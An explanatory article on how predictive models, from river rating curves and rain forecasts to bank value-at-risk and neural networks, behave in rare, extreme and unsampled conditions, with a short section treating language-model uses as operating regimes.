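# How predictive models perform in rare and extreme conditions

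## What are operating regimes and calibration data?

A predictive model is a rule, usually a computer program, for estimating something people cannot observe, or cannot observe yet, from things they can. Weather services use such models to estimate tomorrow's chance of rain from today's measurements of the air. Banks use them to estimate losses on loans, and water authorities use them to estimate how much water a river is carrying. Developers fit a model to past cases and test it on others, most of which come from ordinary conditions because those are common. People then use the model in all conditions, including floods and market crashes. How well it performs in rare and extreme conditions is a separate question from how well it performs on average. Hydrologists, weather forecasters, financial analysts and, more recently, AI developers have studied this question.

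### A river model in a flood

A gauge beside a river measures the height of the water, which hydrologists call the stage. They usually want to know the discharge, the volume flowing past each second, which the gauge doesn't measure. So technicians visit the site, measure depth and speed at many points across the stream to work out the discharge, and record it with the stage. After enough visits, they plot these pairs and draw a line through them, called the rating curve, which converts any later stage into a discharge. The curve is about as simple as a predictive model gets, since it takes one number and returns another.

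The relation between a river's height and its flow changes when the river leaves its banks. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), a rise from 5 to 10 feet might double the flow, while a rise from 15 to 20 feet might quadruple it. Once the water spreads across flat land, one more inch of height can mean a huge increase in flow. A curve drawn only from measurements inside the banks includes no data on flow over the surrounding land.

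Flow within a river's banks and flow across the fields are two operating regimes. The term comes from engineering. In *Constructing NARMAX models using ARMAX models*, Johansen and Foss modeled complicated industrial systems by joining several simple models, each good for part of the system's range. They listed startup, shutdown, maintenance and faulty operation as regimes separate from normal running, and formally defined a regime as a set of operating points at which the system behaves approximately linearly. A broader definition, which also works for markets and software, is a set of conditions under which people use a model and within which its errors behave similarly. Calm markets are one regime and a crash is another. The boundaries between regimes are often less sharp than a riverbank, and Johansen and Foss expected smooth transitions more often than jumps.

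Flood measurements are scarce for practical reasons. In an older study for the USGS, Bailey and Ray observed that hydrologists often cannot measure a flood's peak when it occurs because the roads may be impassable. *Uncertainty of flood discharge estimates* (2006) drew on several hundred French gauging stations and found that more than half of the rating curves had no measurement above a two-year flood, the size a river reaches about once every two years.

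In September 2013, a flood on Saint Vrain Creek at Lyons, Colorado, rose above the top of the gauge's rating curve, which converts water height to flow. *Rating Extensions for Water Resources Streamgages* (Malers and Stewart, 2015) reports that at 11 p.m. on the 11th the water reached 3.97 feet, the highest point on the curve, which corresponded to a flow of 1,720 cubic feet per second. The gauge kept recording heights, apparently very well, until the flood destroyed it, but the curve could not convert those heights to flows.

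### Setting a model and checking it

People use calibration data to set or check a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or its stated confidence. In a rating curve, which converts river height to flow, the parameters determine how steep the line is, and new measurements can change the slope considerably. In an example from USGS's *Creating the Rating Curve*, extra readings at high and low water changed the slope, so the same river height converted to a noticeably smaller flow.

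Larger models work the same way. A watershed model turns rainfall into streamflow, and it does so by lumping whole hillsides of soil and vegetation into a few imaginary storage tanks. Nobody can go out and measure the properties of an imaginary tank. Yilmaz, Vrugt and colleagues, in *Model Calibration in Watershed Hydrology*, describe the usual solution: adjust the parameters until the model's output matches the river's past behavior as closely as possible. The traditional measure of closeness is the sum of squared errors,

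F(θ) = Σ (predicted flow − observed flow)²,

where θ stands for the parameters and the sum runs over every time step in the record. Squaring makes big misses count for much more than small ones, and so, as Yilmaz and colleagues point out, this measure puts strong emphasis on high flows. A modeler who cares more about droughts can take logarithms of the flows first. Either way, the choice of formula already favors one regime over another, before anyone has looked at which regimes the record contains.

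The second use of the record is to check the model. The modeler holds back part of the record, runs the finished model on that period and compares the results with what was recorded. Yilmaz and colleagues consider this a minimum requirement, and they want the held-back period to be long enough to include both dry and wet conditions. Hydrologists commonly call the first use calibration and the second validation, as in course notes from the University of Iowa (2013).

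If the data used to set a model's parameters contain no floods, the parameters describe low water, and if the data used to check the model contain none, modelers can't tell how well it predicts floods. Either problem can occur without the other. In river records, most of the "observed" flows are water heights that a rating curve has converted to flows. Above the highest measured flow, the rating curve is extrapolated, so a modeler who compares the watershed model with the record is comparing one extrapolation with another.

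### Calibrated probabilities

Many models return a probability instead of a single number, and here the word calibration has a different sense. A hydrologist's calibrated model is one whose parameters somebody has fitted. A forecaster's calibrated model is one whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of all the days with a 30 percent forecast, it rains on 30 percent. "Calibrated", said of a model, is clearest when kept for this second sense. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, write the condition as

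p(x = 1 | f) = f for all f,

where f is the forecast probability and x = 1 means that rain fell. They collected almost 13 million rain forecasts from three American providers over two years and compared them with the records of 734 weather stations. The following figures, from the University of Texas' *What's the chance of rain?*, cover one part of that collection, The Weather Channel's forecasts for California and Nevada from October to March.

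| Forecast chance of rain | How often it rained, 1 day ahead | How often it rained, 9 days ahead | All lead times together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 16% | 11% |
| 30% | 31% | 24% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| 70% | 75% | fewer than 30 forecasts | 79% |
| 90% | 92% | fewer than 30 forecasts | 90% |

The provider's rain forecasts are close to calibrated one day ahead but badly calibrated nine days ahead. At nine days, it rained only 17 percent of the time when the forecast gave a 50 percent chance. If different lead times count as different operating regimes, the provider's calibration depends on the regime.

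The last column pools the forecasts from all regimes. A pooled score averages performance over all cases, whatever their regime, so it can be good even when performance is poor in some regimes. When pooled, the 10 percent forecasts look almost perfect, because rain followed 11 percent of them. But rain followed 4 percent of those made one day ahead and 16 percent of those made nine days ahead.

A well-calibrated forecast is not always useful. Bickel and colleagues note that a forecaster who gave the long-run average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated. That forecast would not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

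### Rare, extreme and unsampled

We need two more terms to tell the kinds of unusual condition apart. The tail of a distribution is the part that holds its rarest and most extreme values, such as the few annual flood peaks that stand far above the rest. The support of a data source is the range of conditions to which that source gives some probability, which may be much wider than the range it has recorded so far. For example, an automatic gauge that survives floods will eventually record a great one if it runs for long enough, so great floods are within its support. They are outside the support of measurements by a technician who can never reach the river when the roads are under water, however many visits they make.

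A **rare regime** occurs in the data, but seldom, and the problem it raises is too few cases. Bickel and colleagues count a forecast as calibrated if the observed frequency lies within

f ± 2.576 √( f(1 − f) / N ),

where N is the number of forecasts. If the forecasts are honest and independent of one another, the observed frequency should fall in this band 99 percent of the time. For a 50 percent forecast issued 40 times, the band runs from about 30 to 70 percent, so a forecaster who is wrong by 15 points will probably pass. With 4,000 forecasts it narrows to between 48 and 52 percent. Because of the square root, a band one tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many cases. (Real forecasts are not independent, since rainy days cluster, and this makes matters somewhat worse.) The cure is at least plain, if slow. More cases of the same kind will settle the question.

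An **extreme regime** lies at or beyond the edge of the values observed so far, where the tail of the distribution is uncertain. Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler's *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023) reports that before July 2021, the highest flow measured at the Altenahr gauge on the river Ahr in western Germany was 236 cubic meters per second, in June 2016. From the measurements, the authorities had calculated a 100-year flood of 241 cubic meters per second. A 100-year flood has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any given year, so a 74-year record has a 48 percent chance (0.99 to the 74th power) of containing none. Estimates for such floods therefore rely on a curve that statisticians fit to smaller floods and extend upward.

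The flood of July 2021 killed more than 180 people in Germany. *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* (Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues, 2023) reports an estimate by Vorogushyn and colleagues, based on one river's gauge record from 1946 to 2019, that a flood of that size should return less than once in 100 million years. Ludwig and colleagues call this "very unrealistic". Including reconstructed floods on the same river since 1804 shortens the estimated return period to roughly 10,000 years.

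The official estimates for the Ahr had left out the great floods of 1804 and 1910 because continuous measurement began only in 1946. The 2021 flood far exceeded anything in the gauge data, but flood marks and reconstructions covering two centuries show that the 1804 flood was comparable. Sediments in the valley floor now extend the record further. In Scientific Frontline's *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (2026), the Leipzig geographer Christoph Zielhofer says such floods are "not the exception but the rule" on the centennial to millennial scale. Whether a flood counts as extreme therefore depends partly on the record used for comparison.

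An **unsampled regime** is one from which the available data contain no cases. No run of smaller cases clearly leads up to it either, so the data provide no evidence about it without assumptions. A model will usually still return a number. *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* gives the example of a simple model that predicts how many passengers enter one Chicago train station each day. Its training data began in January 2001, and its typical error was 865 riders on the last two weeks of August 2016, which the modelers had held back. In June 2020, during the pandemic, its typical error was 17,200 riders. On June 1, the recorded number of riders was two, while the model predicted about 20,100, with a 95 percent interval of 15,900 to 24,300.

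The model's interval was about as wide in 2020 as in 2016, so a user who looked only at the stated uncertainty would have had no warning. Its width reflected how much ridership had differed from the model's estimates over fifteen years that included nothing like the collapse of 2020.

Assumptions can also hold, unlike the assumption that Chicago commuters' habits would carry over to June 2020. Bailey and Ray tested a way of computing the upper part of a rating curve from the hydraulics of the channel, without flood measurements. At 28 sites where flow measurements existed for comparison, they found that the agreement between the computed curves and the measurements was generally "remarkably good".

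It can be hard to tell whether a regime is rare or unsampled. The rain table doesn't give exact counts for the two cells with fewer than 30 forecasts, so each could have 29 or none.

### Regimes of a language model

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and companies now offer the same model for conversation, programming and office work. These uses can also be treated as operating regimes. In ordinary chat, a person reads each reply and can object to it. In a long agent task, the model works through many steps by itself, opening files and running other programs, and an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. When a model works alongside other agents, much of what it reads comes from other models rather than people. In high-stakes situations, the model may move money or delete records in ways that nobody can undo.

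Here, developers are usually predicting their own model's behavior, such as how often it will give false information or exceed its instructions. Their calibration data are test results and records of past use. Most of those records may be chats, with only a small share of long agent tasks, which would make such tasks a rare regime. A task longer or more complex than any so far would be an extreme one. The data may have no examples of situations that testers cannot responsibly stage because the harm would be real.

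A hydrologist can survey the height of a river's bank to find where one regime stops. Nobody has an equivalent survey for a language model, so the division into chat, agent work and other regimes is a working guess, and a developer has to check whether errors within each group behave alike.

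## Why can a well-calibrated model fail in rare conditions?

Developers who don't sort their test cases into regimes have only a pooled score to go on, and a pooled score is a weighted average. The error in each operating regime counts in proportion to that regime's share of the cases:

pooled error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …,

where w is a regime's share and e is the average error within it. Suppose a model misses by 2 percent in ordinary conditions, which make up 99 percent of cases, and by 40 percent in the other 1 percent. The pooled error is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 40 = 2.38 percent. Few readers of that figure would guess that it included misses of 40 percent.

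The weights also influence what developers choose to fix. Removing the rare regime's error would lower the pooled error by 0.4 percentage points. Reducing the ordinary error from 2 to 1.5 percent would lower it by almost 0.5, so a team that ranks versions of its model by pooled error will prefer the second improvement. But if the score squares each error, as the traditional measure in hydrology does, the ordinary regime contributes 0.99 × 4 and the rare regime contributes 0.01 × 1,600, which is four-fifths of the total.

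Errors in predicted probabilities can also cancel across regimes, as they did in the pooled rain forecasts. Suppose a bank's model predicts a 10 percent chance of default for every loan. In normal times, 9.6 percent of the loans default. In a recession, which affects 1 percent of the loans in the record, half of them do. Out of 10,000 loans, about 950 ordinary ones and 50 recession ones default, for a total of 1,000, or 10 percent. The model is calibrated overall but understates the risk of default in a recession by a factor of five.

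The test that Bickel and colleagues used for rain forecasts would not detect this fault when all the forecasts are pooled. For 10,000 forecasts of 10 percent, it accepts any observed frequency between 9.2 and 10.8 percent. For the 100 recession loans alone, it accepts about 2 to 18 percent, so the observed 50 percent fails by a wide margin. The true range is wider because loans in one recession tend to fail together. A hundred cases can therefore be enough to detect a large fault, if someone has marked which cases they are.

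### Intervals sized from past errors

A model can carry a mathematical guarantee and still have this weakness. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that put an interval around each prediction, sized from the model's past errors so that a chosen share of outcomes falls inside. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version. The modeler fits the model on one part of the data, then uses it to predict the rest, which serve as calibration data. The modeler records the size of each miss and ranks them. With n misses and a tolerated failure rate α (0.1 for 90 percent coverage), the interval extends on both sides of each new prediction by

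q = the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest miss,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 misses and a 90 percent target, q is the 90th smallest.

The guarantee comes from ranking the misses by size. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts the outcome inside the interval. This holds even for a bad model, whose larger misses produce wider intervals.

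A 90 percent coverage guarantee is an average over all cases, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95 percent of all patients but for none of those under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. If a rare condition accounts for 1 percent of cases and the intervals there never contain the outcome, the 90 percent guarantee still holds as long as coverage elsewhere reaches 0.90 / 0.99, or 90.9 percent. In the simple version of the method, every interval also has the same width, so the intervals are too narrow wherever prediction errors are unusually large.

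No useful method can repair this failure by guaranteeing 90 percent coverage under every condition separately, however rare, unless it makes assumptions about the data. Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman showed this in earlier work, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof. The proof can be illustrated with two rivers that are identical, except that the second has a minute chance of standing at one exact water height with one exact flow. That flow can be any value, however absurd. A record of ordinary length would almost certainly not include this event, so the data from the two rivers would look the same.

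A method that works for every possible river must include the absurd flow in its interval for the second river at least 90 percent of the time. Since the data don't distinguish the two rivers, it must do the same for the first. The chosen flow could have been any number, so the interval must be infinitely wide at least 90 percent of the time. This holds even if the real river behaves normally, because the method must also work for rivers that don't. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility proofs for estimates of the average or median outcome under given conditions.

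Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, the right coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, but it turned out to be almost as demanding. They proved that no method can do substantially better than running the ordinary procedure with a failure rate of α × δ, where α is the failure rate allowed within each group. To get 90 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least 1 percent of cases, a modeler would need 99.9 percent coverage overall. That would be enough because if one case in a thousand fails, and all the failures fall in the same 1 percent group, they make up a tenth of it.

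These proofs apply to methods that assume nothing about how conditions relate to outcomes. If the modeler assumes that the relation changes smoothly, nearby cases provide information about a condition missing from the record, and coverage for that condition can approach the target as data accumulate. Whether this assumption is safe depends on the subject, and it may not be safe for a river about to overflow its banks.

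### Calibrating each regime separately

When modelers can name the regimes in advance, a more practical option is to sort the calibration data by regime and compute a separate q for each, so that flood predictions get intervals based on flood errors. The argument about ranks then applies within each regime, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage in each is at least 1 − α on average.

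The price is a minimum number of cases per regime. The formula for q picks out a position in the ranked list of misses, and that position has to exist. With n cases in the regime, this requires

(1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1.

The method needs at least 9 cases from the regime for 90 percent coverage and at least 99 for 99 percent coverage. With fewer, it returns an infinitely wide interval. If the regime makes up 1 percent of the data, collecting 9 cases takes about 900 observations, and collecting 99 takes about 9,900.

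The minimum number of cases produces a finite interval but not a dependable one. With 9 cases and a 90 percent target, q is the largest of the 9 misses. Coverage would average 90 percent over many sets of 9 cases, but about 13 percent of those sets would give intervals that cover less than 80 percent of future outcomes. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) warns that coverage varies widely when groups have few calibration cases. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) applies the method to survey respondents, with 32 cases in the smallest group and 355 in the largest. The ranking formula gives both groups average coverage of between 90 and 91 percent, but from one calibration sample to another, coverage would typically vary by about 5 percentage points in the small group and by less than 2 in the large one.

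Regimes can also overlap. A storm can belong to both the winter and coastal regimes, but simple sorting puts it in only one. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) presents a method that achieves the chosen coverage in every group on a finite list, even if the groups overlap. But Barber and colleagues show that if the collection of groups is too rich for the amount of data, protecting them becomes as hard as protecting every possible group. Someone still has to decide which regimes matter, and a small regime left off the list has no coverage guarantee.

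### Calibration in the tail

Calibrating by regime works if forecasters know the regime when they make the prediction. With floods and storms they often don't, because the extreme outcome is what they are trying to predict. They can instead issue a probability distribution over all possible values, and users then need to know whether the probabilities in its tail are right.

Forecasters usually check the calibration of a probabilistic forecast by looking up, after the event, the probability it gave to values at or below the one that occurred. Over many calibrated forecasts, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proves that forecasts can pass this check perfectly and still give extreme values the wrong probabilities.

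In one example, the outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Before each draw, the forecaster tosses a coin and announces one of two ranges, either −1 to 1 or 0 to 2, again with all values equally likely. The outcome always falls in the upper half of the low range or the lower half of the high range. Over many draws, its position within the announced range is spread evenly from bottom to top, so the forecaster passes the calibration test. But the forecaster greatly overestimates the chance of values above 0.99, which occur 1 percent of the time. The low forecast gives them a 0.5 percent chance and the high forecast 50.5 percent, for an average of 25.5 percent, about 25 times the true rate.

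Allen and colleagues therefore define tail calibration by two conditions, which must hold as the threshold t rises toward the highest possible outcome. The first concerns occurrence: outcomes above t should happen as often as the forecasts say, so that the ratio of the actual frequency to the average forecast probability approaches 1. The second concerns severity. Among the cases that do exceed t, the size of the excess should match the part of the forecast distribution above t,

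Fₜ(x) = [F(t + x) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)],

where F(y) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than y. To test severity, the forecaster repeats the even-spread check using Fₜ. Both conditions are necessary, since a forecast can give the right number of floods and still be badly wrong about their size.

Allen and colleagues tested whether one-day rainfall forecasts gave heavy rain the right probability, using 81,548 forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. Each began as an ensemble, a set of 51 forecasts for the same moment whose spread expresses uncertainty. A standard statistical correction made the forecasts considerably more reliable overall, and most practitioners would have accepted them by the usual check. But the corrected forecasts gave heavy rain too little probability, and the problem grew worse as the threshold rose from 5 to 15 millimeters, a level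 that only about one observation in 200 exceeds. Allen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the bell-like curve the correction assumes for rainfall. A forecaster who ignored the day's weather and always issued the true long-run distribution of rain would have given heavy rain the right probability overall, but couldn't have warned anyone of a particular storm.

In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can train a model to be better calibrated in the tail. They used three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations and counted winds above 12.5 meters per second, roughly the top 2.5 percent, as extreme. Developers usually train such models to minimize a score for the whole distribution. Wessel and colleagues added a second term to that score and varied what it measured.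 The results below compare this approach with ordinary training for the simplest of their three models, a linear correction of the UK Met Office's ensemble.

| Term added in training | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a miscalibrated tail | 65% better | 187% worse | 4.8% worse |
| Extra weight on accuracy in high winds | 45% better | 14% worse | 0.1% worse |
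| Penalty for overall miscalibration | 10% worse | 17% better | 0.3% worse |

Overall calibration worsened by 187 percent, but it was good to begin with, so the loss was smaller in absolute terms than the gain in the tail. The option in the second row is probably better for most users because it achieves about two-thirds of the tail improvement with a small fraction of the loss in overall calibration.

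The trade-off arises because the model's distribution has a fixed shape, a bell curve cut off at zero. Stretching the curve to fit strong winds worsens its fit to light winds. If a model could represent the true distribution, the same settings would fit both. In each of the two more flexible models, both neural networks, giving extra weight to high winds improved tail calibration by about 49 percent and also slightly improved overall calibration.

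Flexible models had a different problem, because their calibration in the tail could depend on chance. Wessel and colleagues trained one of the networks 100 times on the same data, varying only the random choices made in training. All 100 versions were well calibrated overall and had nearly identical overall scores, but in the tail some were reasonably calibrated and others were severely wrong. A developer who picked among them by overall score would in effect be picking their calibration in the tail at random. Wessel and colleagues also wanted to test higher wind thresholds but didn't have enough data.

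### Value-at-risk and the crisis of 2007–08

Large banks have made their own tail forecasts since the early 1990s. Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, chosen share of days, usually 1 percent. Most banks estimate it by applying each day's market movements from recent years to their current positions and finding the loss that only the worst 1 percent of those days exceed. Supervisors use VaR to set the capital a bank must hold against trading losses. Their rules required at least one year of history, which could be a calm year.

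A loss limit calibrated in a calm period can fail when volatility rises. Suppose daily returns follow a normal distribution with a volatility (standard deviation) of 1 percent. The 99 percent limit, which losses should exceed on only 1 percent of days, is then a loss of 2.33 percent. If volatility rises to 4 percent and the limit stays the same, a loss of 2.33 percent is only 0.58 standard deviations from the average, and losses exceed it on about 28 percent of days. That is about 71 breaches in a 252-day trading year, instead of two or three. Even if a bank had doubled its limit, losses would still exceed it on about 12 percent of days.

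Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* counts banks' VaR breaches in the third quarter of 2007, as markets worsened. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a 99 percent limit should produce fewer than one breach and a 95 percent limit about three. At 99 percent, UBS reported 16 breaches, its first since 1998, and Credit Suisse reported seven. At 95 percent, Bear Stearns had 10 and Goldman Sachs five. Lehman Brothers had three, about the expected number, but was bankrupt within a year or so. Merrill Lynch admitted that VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses". Campbell's *The risk of value-at-risk* reports that breaches soared in 2008 even as most banks' VaR figures rose steeply.

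The clearest evidence comes from daily records that five large American banks gave the Federal Reserve. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, followed them from the early 2000s through the crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five banks had breach rates that did not differ significantly from the intended 1 percent. By the pooled score, their models were fine. But almost all the breaches came after June 2007. Before then, most of the banks had hardly any, and their limits were on average about twice as wide as their results required. Too much caution in calm years had cancelled too little in the crisis, much as the errors did in the example of the loans. (Part of the early caution was an accident of accounting, since the banks' daily results included fees that VaR left out.)

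The banks used between one and five years of market history, three on average, so their estimates responded slowly to new turmoil. At two of the five, VaR barely rose while large losses continued. O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' figures with those from GARCH, a simple formula that raises its estimate of volatility after large movements and lowers it after small ones. They applied it to each bank's own profits and losses. GARCH was more accurate than the banks' models before the crisis. During the crisis it still had too many breaches, but fewer than the banks' models had, and its breaches did not cluster.

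GARCH did better even without a crisis in its early data because it assumes that large movements tend to follow large movements, as they did in 2007 and 2008. But its estimates rose too much after a single bad day, and it didn't show which positions were causing the risk. The banks' own figures were better at predicting the size of the next day's swing, even though they set the limit at the wrong level.

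Even an accurate VaR describes only how often losses exceed the limit, which is the occurrence half of tail calibration. Analysts measure severity with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days when losses exceed it. O'Brien and Szerszen also estimated expected shortfall, and their estimates were reasonably close before the crisis but too low during it.

### A rule that calibration include a crisis

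The Basel Committee, the international group of supervisors that sets standards for bank capital, revised its rules in July 2009. Its *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) notes that trading losses at most banks had been far larger than the minimum capital the old rules required. The new rules required banks to calculate a second figure, stressed value-at-risk (VaR), for their current portfolio. The model's inputs for this figure must come from a continuous year of severe market stress relevant to the bank's positions. The Committee suggested 2007/2008 for many portfolios, but banks must also consider other periods, and a supervisor must approve the choice.

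Stressed VaR did not replace the ordinary kind. The new requirement adds them:

capital = max(VaR, m × average VaR) + max(sVaR, m′ × average sVaR),

where sVaR is stressed VaR, the averages cover the past 60 business days, and supervisors set the multipliers m and m′ at 3 or more. Take the earlier example, in which volatility is four times as high in a crisis, and call the calm VaR V. Under the old rule the bank needs 3V in calm times. Under the new one it needs 3V + 12V = 15V, five times as much.

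The sum also makes the bank's requirement rise proportionally less in a crisis. Under the old rule, it would quadruple from 3V to 12V, just when capital was hardest to find. Under the new rule, it rises by 60 percent, from 15V to 24V. The Committee wanted the requirement to be steadier as well as higher.

A model calibrated to a year of stress instead of a calm period still reflects only one past regime, and the next crisis may not resemble it. The Committee's list of past disturbances includes a crash in shares in 1987, a breakdown of European exchange rates in 1992 and 1993, a fall in bonds in 1994, Russia's default in 1998 and the subprime mortgage crisis. A portfolio that would have come through one of these comfortably might have collapsed in another.

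The rules partly meet this objection. They suggest that banks consider applying historical price movements in both directions, so that data from a year when interest rates plunged can also be used to estimate the effect of an equally sharp rise. The bank then assumes only that the next crisis will bring movements of similar size, not that the same movements will recur. Banks must also run separate stress tests, including scenarios they devise around their own weak points. These tests don't depend on any one year, but they require someone to think of the right scenario. The Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) describes the 2009 changes as a response to the most pressing deficiencies, with structural flaws left for a longer review.

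Later shocks did have other causes. finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Wins Breather Over Risk Spike* reports that the bank's VaR rose by 296 percent to $103 million in the first quarter of 2020, as the pandemic spread. From late 2021, monetary policy and geopolitics unsettled markets for a long time, and Risk.net's *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports that breaches increased again. Those were breaches of ordinary VaR, which still follows recent history, so they don't show whether stressed VaR was high enough. The 2009 rules don't test that either, because they raise a bank's multipliers when its model performs badly but count only breaches of ordinary VaR.

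## What can data say about conditions never sampled?

The Basel Committee could tell banks to calibrate their models on a crisis because the historical record already included one. No such record exists for conditions that have never been sampled, so any prediction about them rests on an assumption that researchers cannot test by collecting more data from conditions already sampled.

Suppose a modeler measures an outcome y at many values of a condition x, all between 0 and 10, and finds that y equals x plus a little noise. Two rules fit these data equally well:

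f(x) = x everywhere

g(x) = x up to 10, and x + 5(x − 10) above 10

At x = 12 the first rule gives 12 and the second gives 22. Below 10 they are the same rule, so any record the modeler could collect there is exactly as probable under one as under the other. Bayes' rule for updating beliefs then gives

odds of f over g afterwards = odds beforehand × 1.

If two rules agree within the sampled range and differ outside it, more readings from that range don't change the odds between them, whether there are a hundred or a billion. Holding back part of the data for a test doesn't help, because both rules get the same score on it. Statisticians call such a relation "not identified" outside the support of the data, which is the range the data covers. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2026) defines extrapolation as inference outside that range. This problem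 is worse than the one that made intervals infinitely wide for rare conditions, because a long enough record would eventually have included a rare case.

Two functions that agree everywhere within the range of the data can still differ beyond it, and how much depends on what the modeler assumes about them. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) measure this by the largest possible difference at a distance δ beyond the data. For straight lines, it is zero. For functions whose slope is never steeper than L, up or down, it is 2Lδ, because one function may rise at the maximum slope while the other falls at it. For example, if a river's flow could change by at most 500 cubic feet per second for each foot of height, two curves that agreed up to the highest measured height could differ by 3,000 cubic feet per second three feet above it. If the modeler assumes only that flow increases with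 height, the difference has no limit, but the flow still can't be lower than it was at the highest measured height.

When a model has many inputs, it is hard to define where the training data end. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes that in high dimensions most new cases lie outside the region that the training points enclose, so nearly every prediction is an extrapolation in this sense. Many of these extrapolations are harmless. Pfister and Bühlmann point out that if the outcome depends only on the first input, a case can be far from all the data in every other input without any loss of accuracy.

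### Counting old cases differently

Sometimes the new conditions do occur in the record, but in the wrong proportions. The modeler can then give each old case the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

where p_old(x) is how often condition x occurs in the data and p_new(x) is how often it will occur in use. Multiplying p_old by w gives p_new, so a weighted average over the old cases estimates the plain average over the new ones. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, credit the method to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000.

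In the earlier example of 10,000 loans, half of the 100 recession loans default, as do 9.6 percent of the rest. If the bank expects 30 percent of next year's loans to face a recession, each recession loan gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.01 = 30 and each ordinary one 0.70 / 0.99 = 0.71. The estimated default rate rises from 10 to 21.7 percent. The estimate is also less certain, because 100 loans now carry 30 percent of the weight. By the usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw², the 10,000 weighted loans are equivalent to about 1,050 equally weighted ones.

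Suppose the record contains no recession. For recession loans p_old is zero, so the weight would be 0.30 divided by 0. The software may not report an error, because it computes weights only for the loans it has. Each ordinary loan gets a weight of 0.7, and the estimated default rate is 0.7 × 9.6 = 6.7 percent, which is lower than the 9.6 percent the bank would get by ignoring the recession. Many programs rescale the weights to average 1, and these return 9.6 percent. Rescaling also hides the only sign of the problem, which is the average weight. Correct weights average about 1 before rescaling, and an average of 0.7 means that 30 percent of the new conditions are missing from the record.

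Reweighting therefore requires p_old to be above zero wherever p_new is (the support condition). Pfister and Bühlmann warn that predictions "can be arbitrarily wrong" if this condition fails. Reweighting also requires the relation between conditions and outcomes to stay the same. For example, next year's recession loans must default as often as those on record. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) lists the support condition among the usual requirements for adapting a model to a new source of data. It lists collecting data from the new source and making assumptions about causes as alternatives.

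Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, describe many common predictors as weighted averages of past outcomes. Reweighting and random forests (averages of many decision trees) use no negative weights, so they can't predict anything above the largest outcome in the data. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, can use negative weights. If y was 10 at x = 1 and 20 at x = 2, the line's prediction at x = 3 is 2 × 20 − 1 × 10 = 30. The negative weight takes the prediction outside the observed range, and it is justified only if the relation really is a line.

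### What common models do beyond their data

Every type of model has a default behavior outside its data, whether or not its user has thought about it. Suppose that the truth is y = x³ and that a modeler has plentiful, noise-free data spread evenly between −2 and 2. At x = 4 the true value is 64. These are the predictions of five models:

| Model | Behavior beyond the data | Prediction at x = 4 |
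|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Continues | 9.6 |
| Decision tree | Stays flat | just under 8 |
| ReLU network that keeps its slope at the edge | Continues in a straight line | 32 |
| Gaussian process with a prior average of 0 | Returns to the prior | about 0 |
| Cubic formula with fitted coefficients | Follows the formula | 64 |

A decision tree sorts cases into groups by yes-or-no questions such as "is x above 1.9?" and gives every case in a group the same prediction. All values of x above the highest threshold fall in one group, so the prediction stays the same however large x gets.

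A ReLU network, a common type of neural network, adds up many simple units, each of which outputs zero below some threshold and a rising straight line above it. The result is a line with many kinks. The number of kinks is finite, so anyone who moves far enough in one direction passes the last of them, and from there on the network is exactly linear. But the last kink may lie well outside the data, where nothing in training controls its position, so the final slope is partly a matter of chance. (Some recurrent networks, which hydrologists use to forecast floods, level off instead.)

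Shen and Meinshausen showed how much chance can affect predictions outside the training range. They trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the quarter of the measurements in which the second pollutant was lowest. The networks had between three and nine layers, and they trained each design ten times from different random starts. Within the training range, all the networks did about equally well. Outside it, the predictions of the ordinary networks scattered across the whole plot, and those of the deeper networks scattered more widely. Shen and Meinshausen note that a user who trains several networks can see where they disagree and treat that as a warning. Ten copies of a decision tree would give no such warning, because they would all predict a constant value outside the training range.

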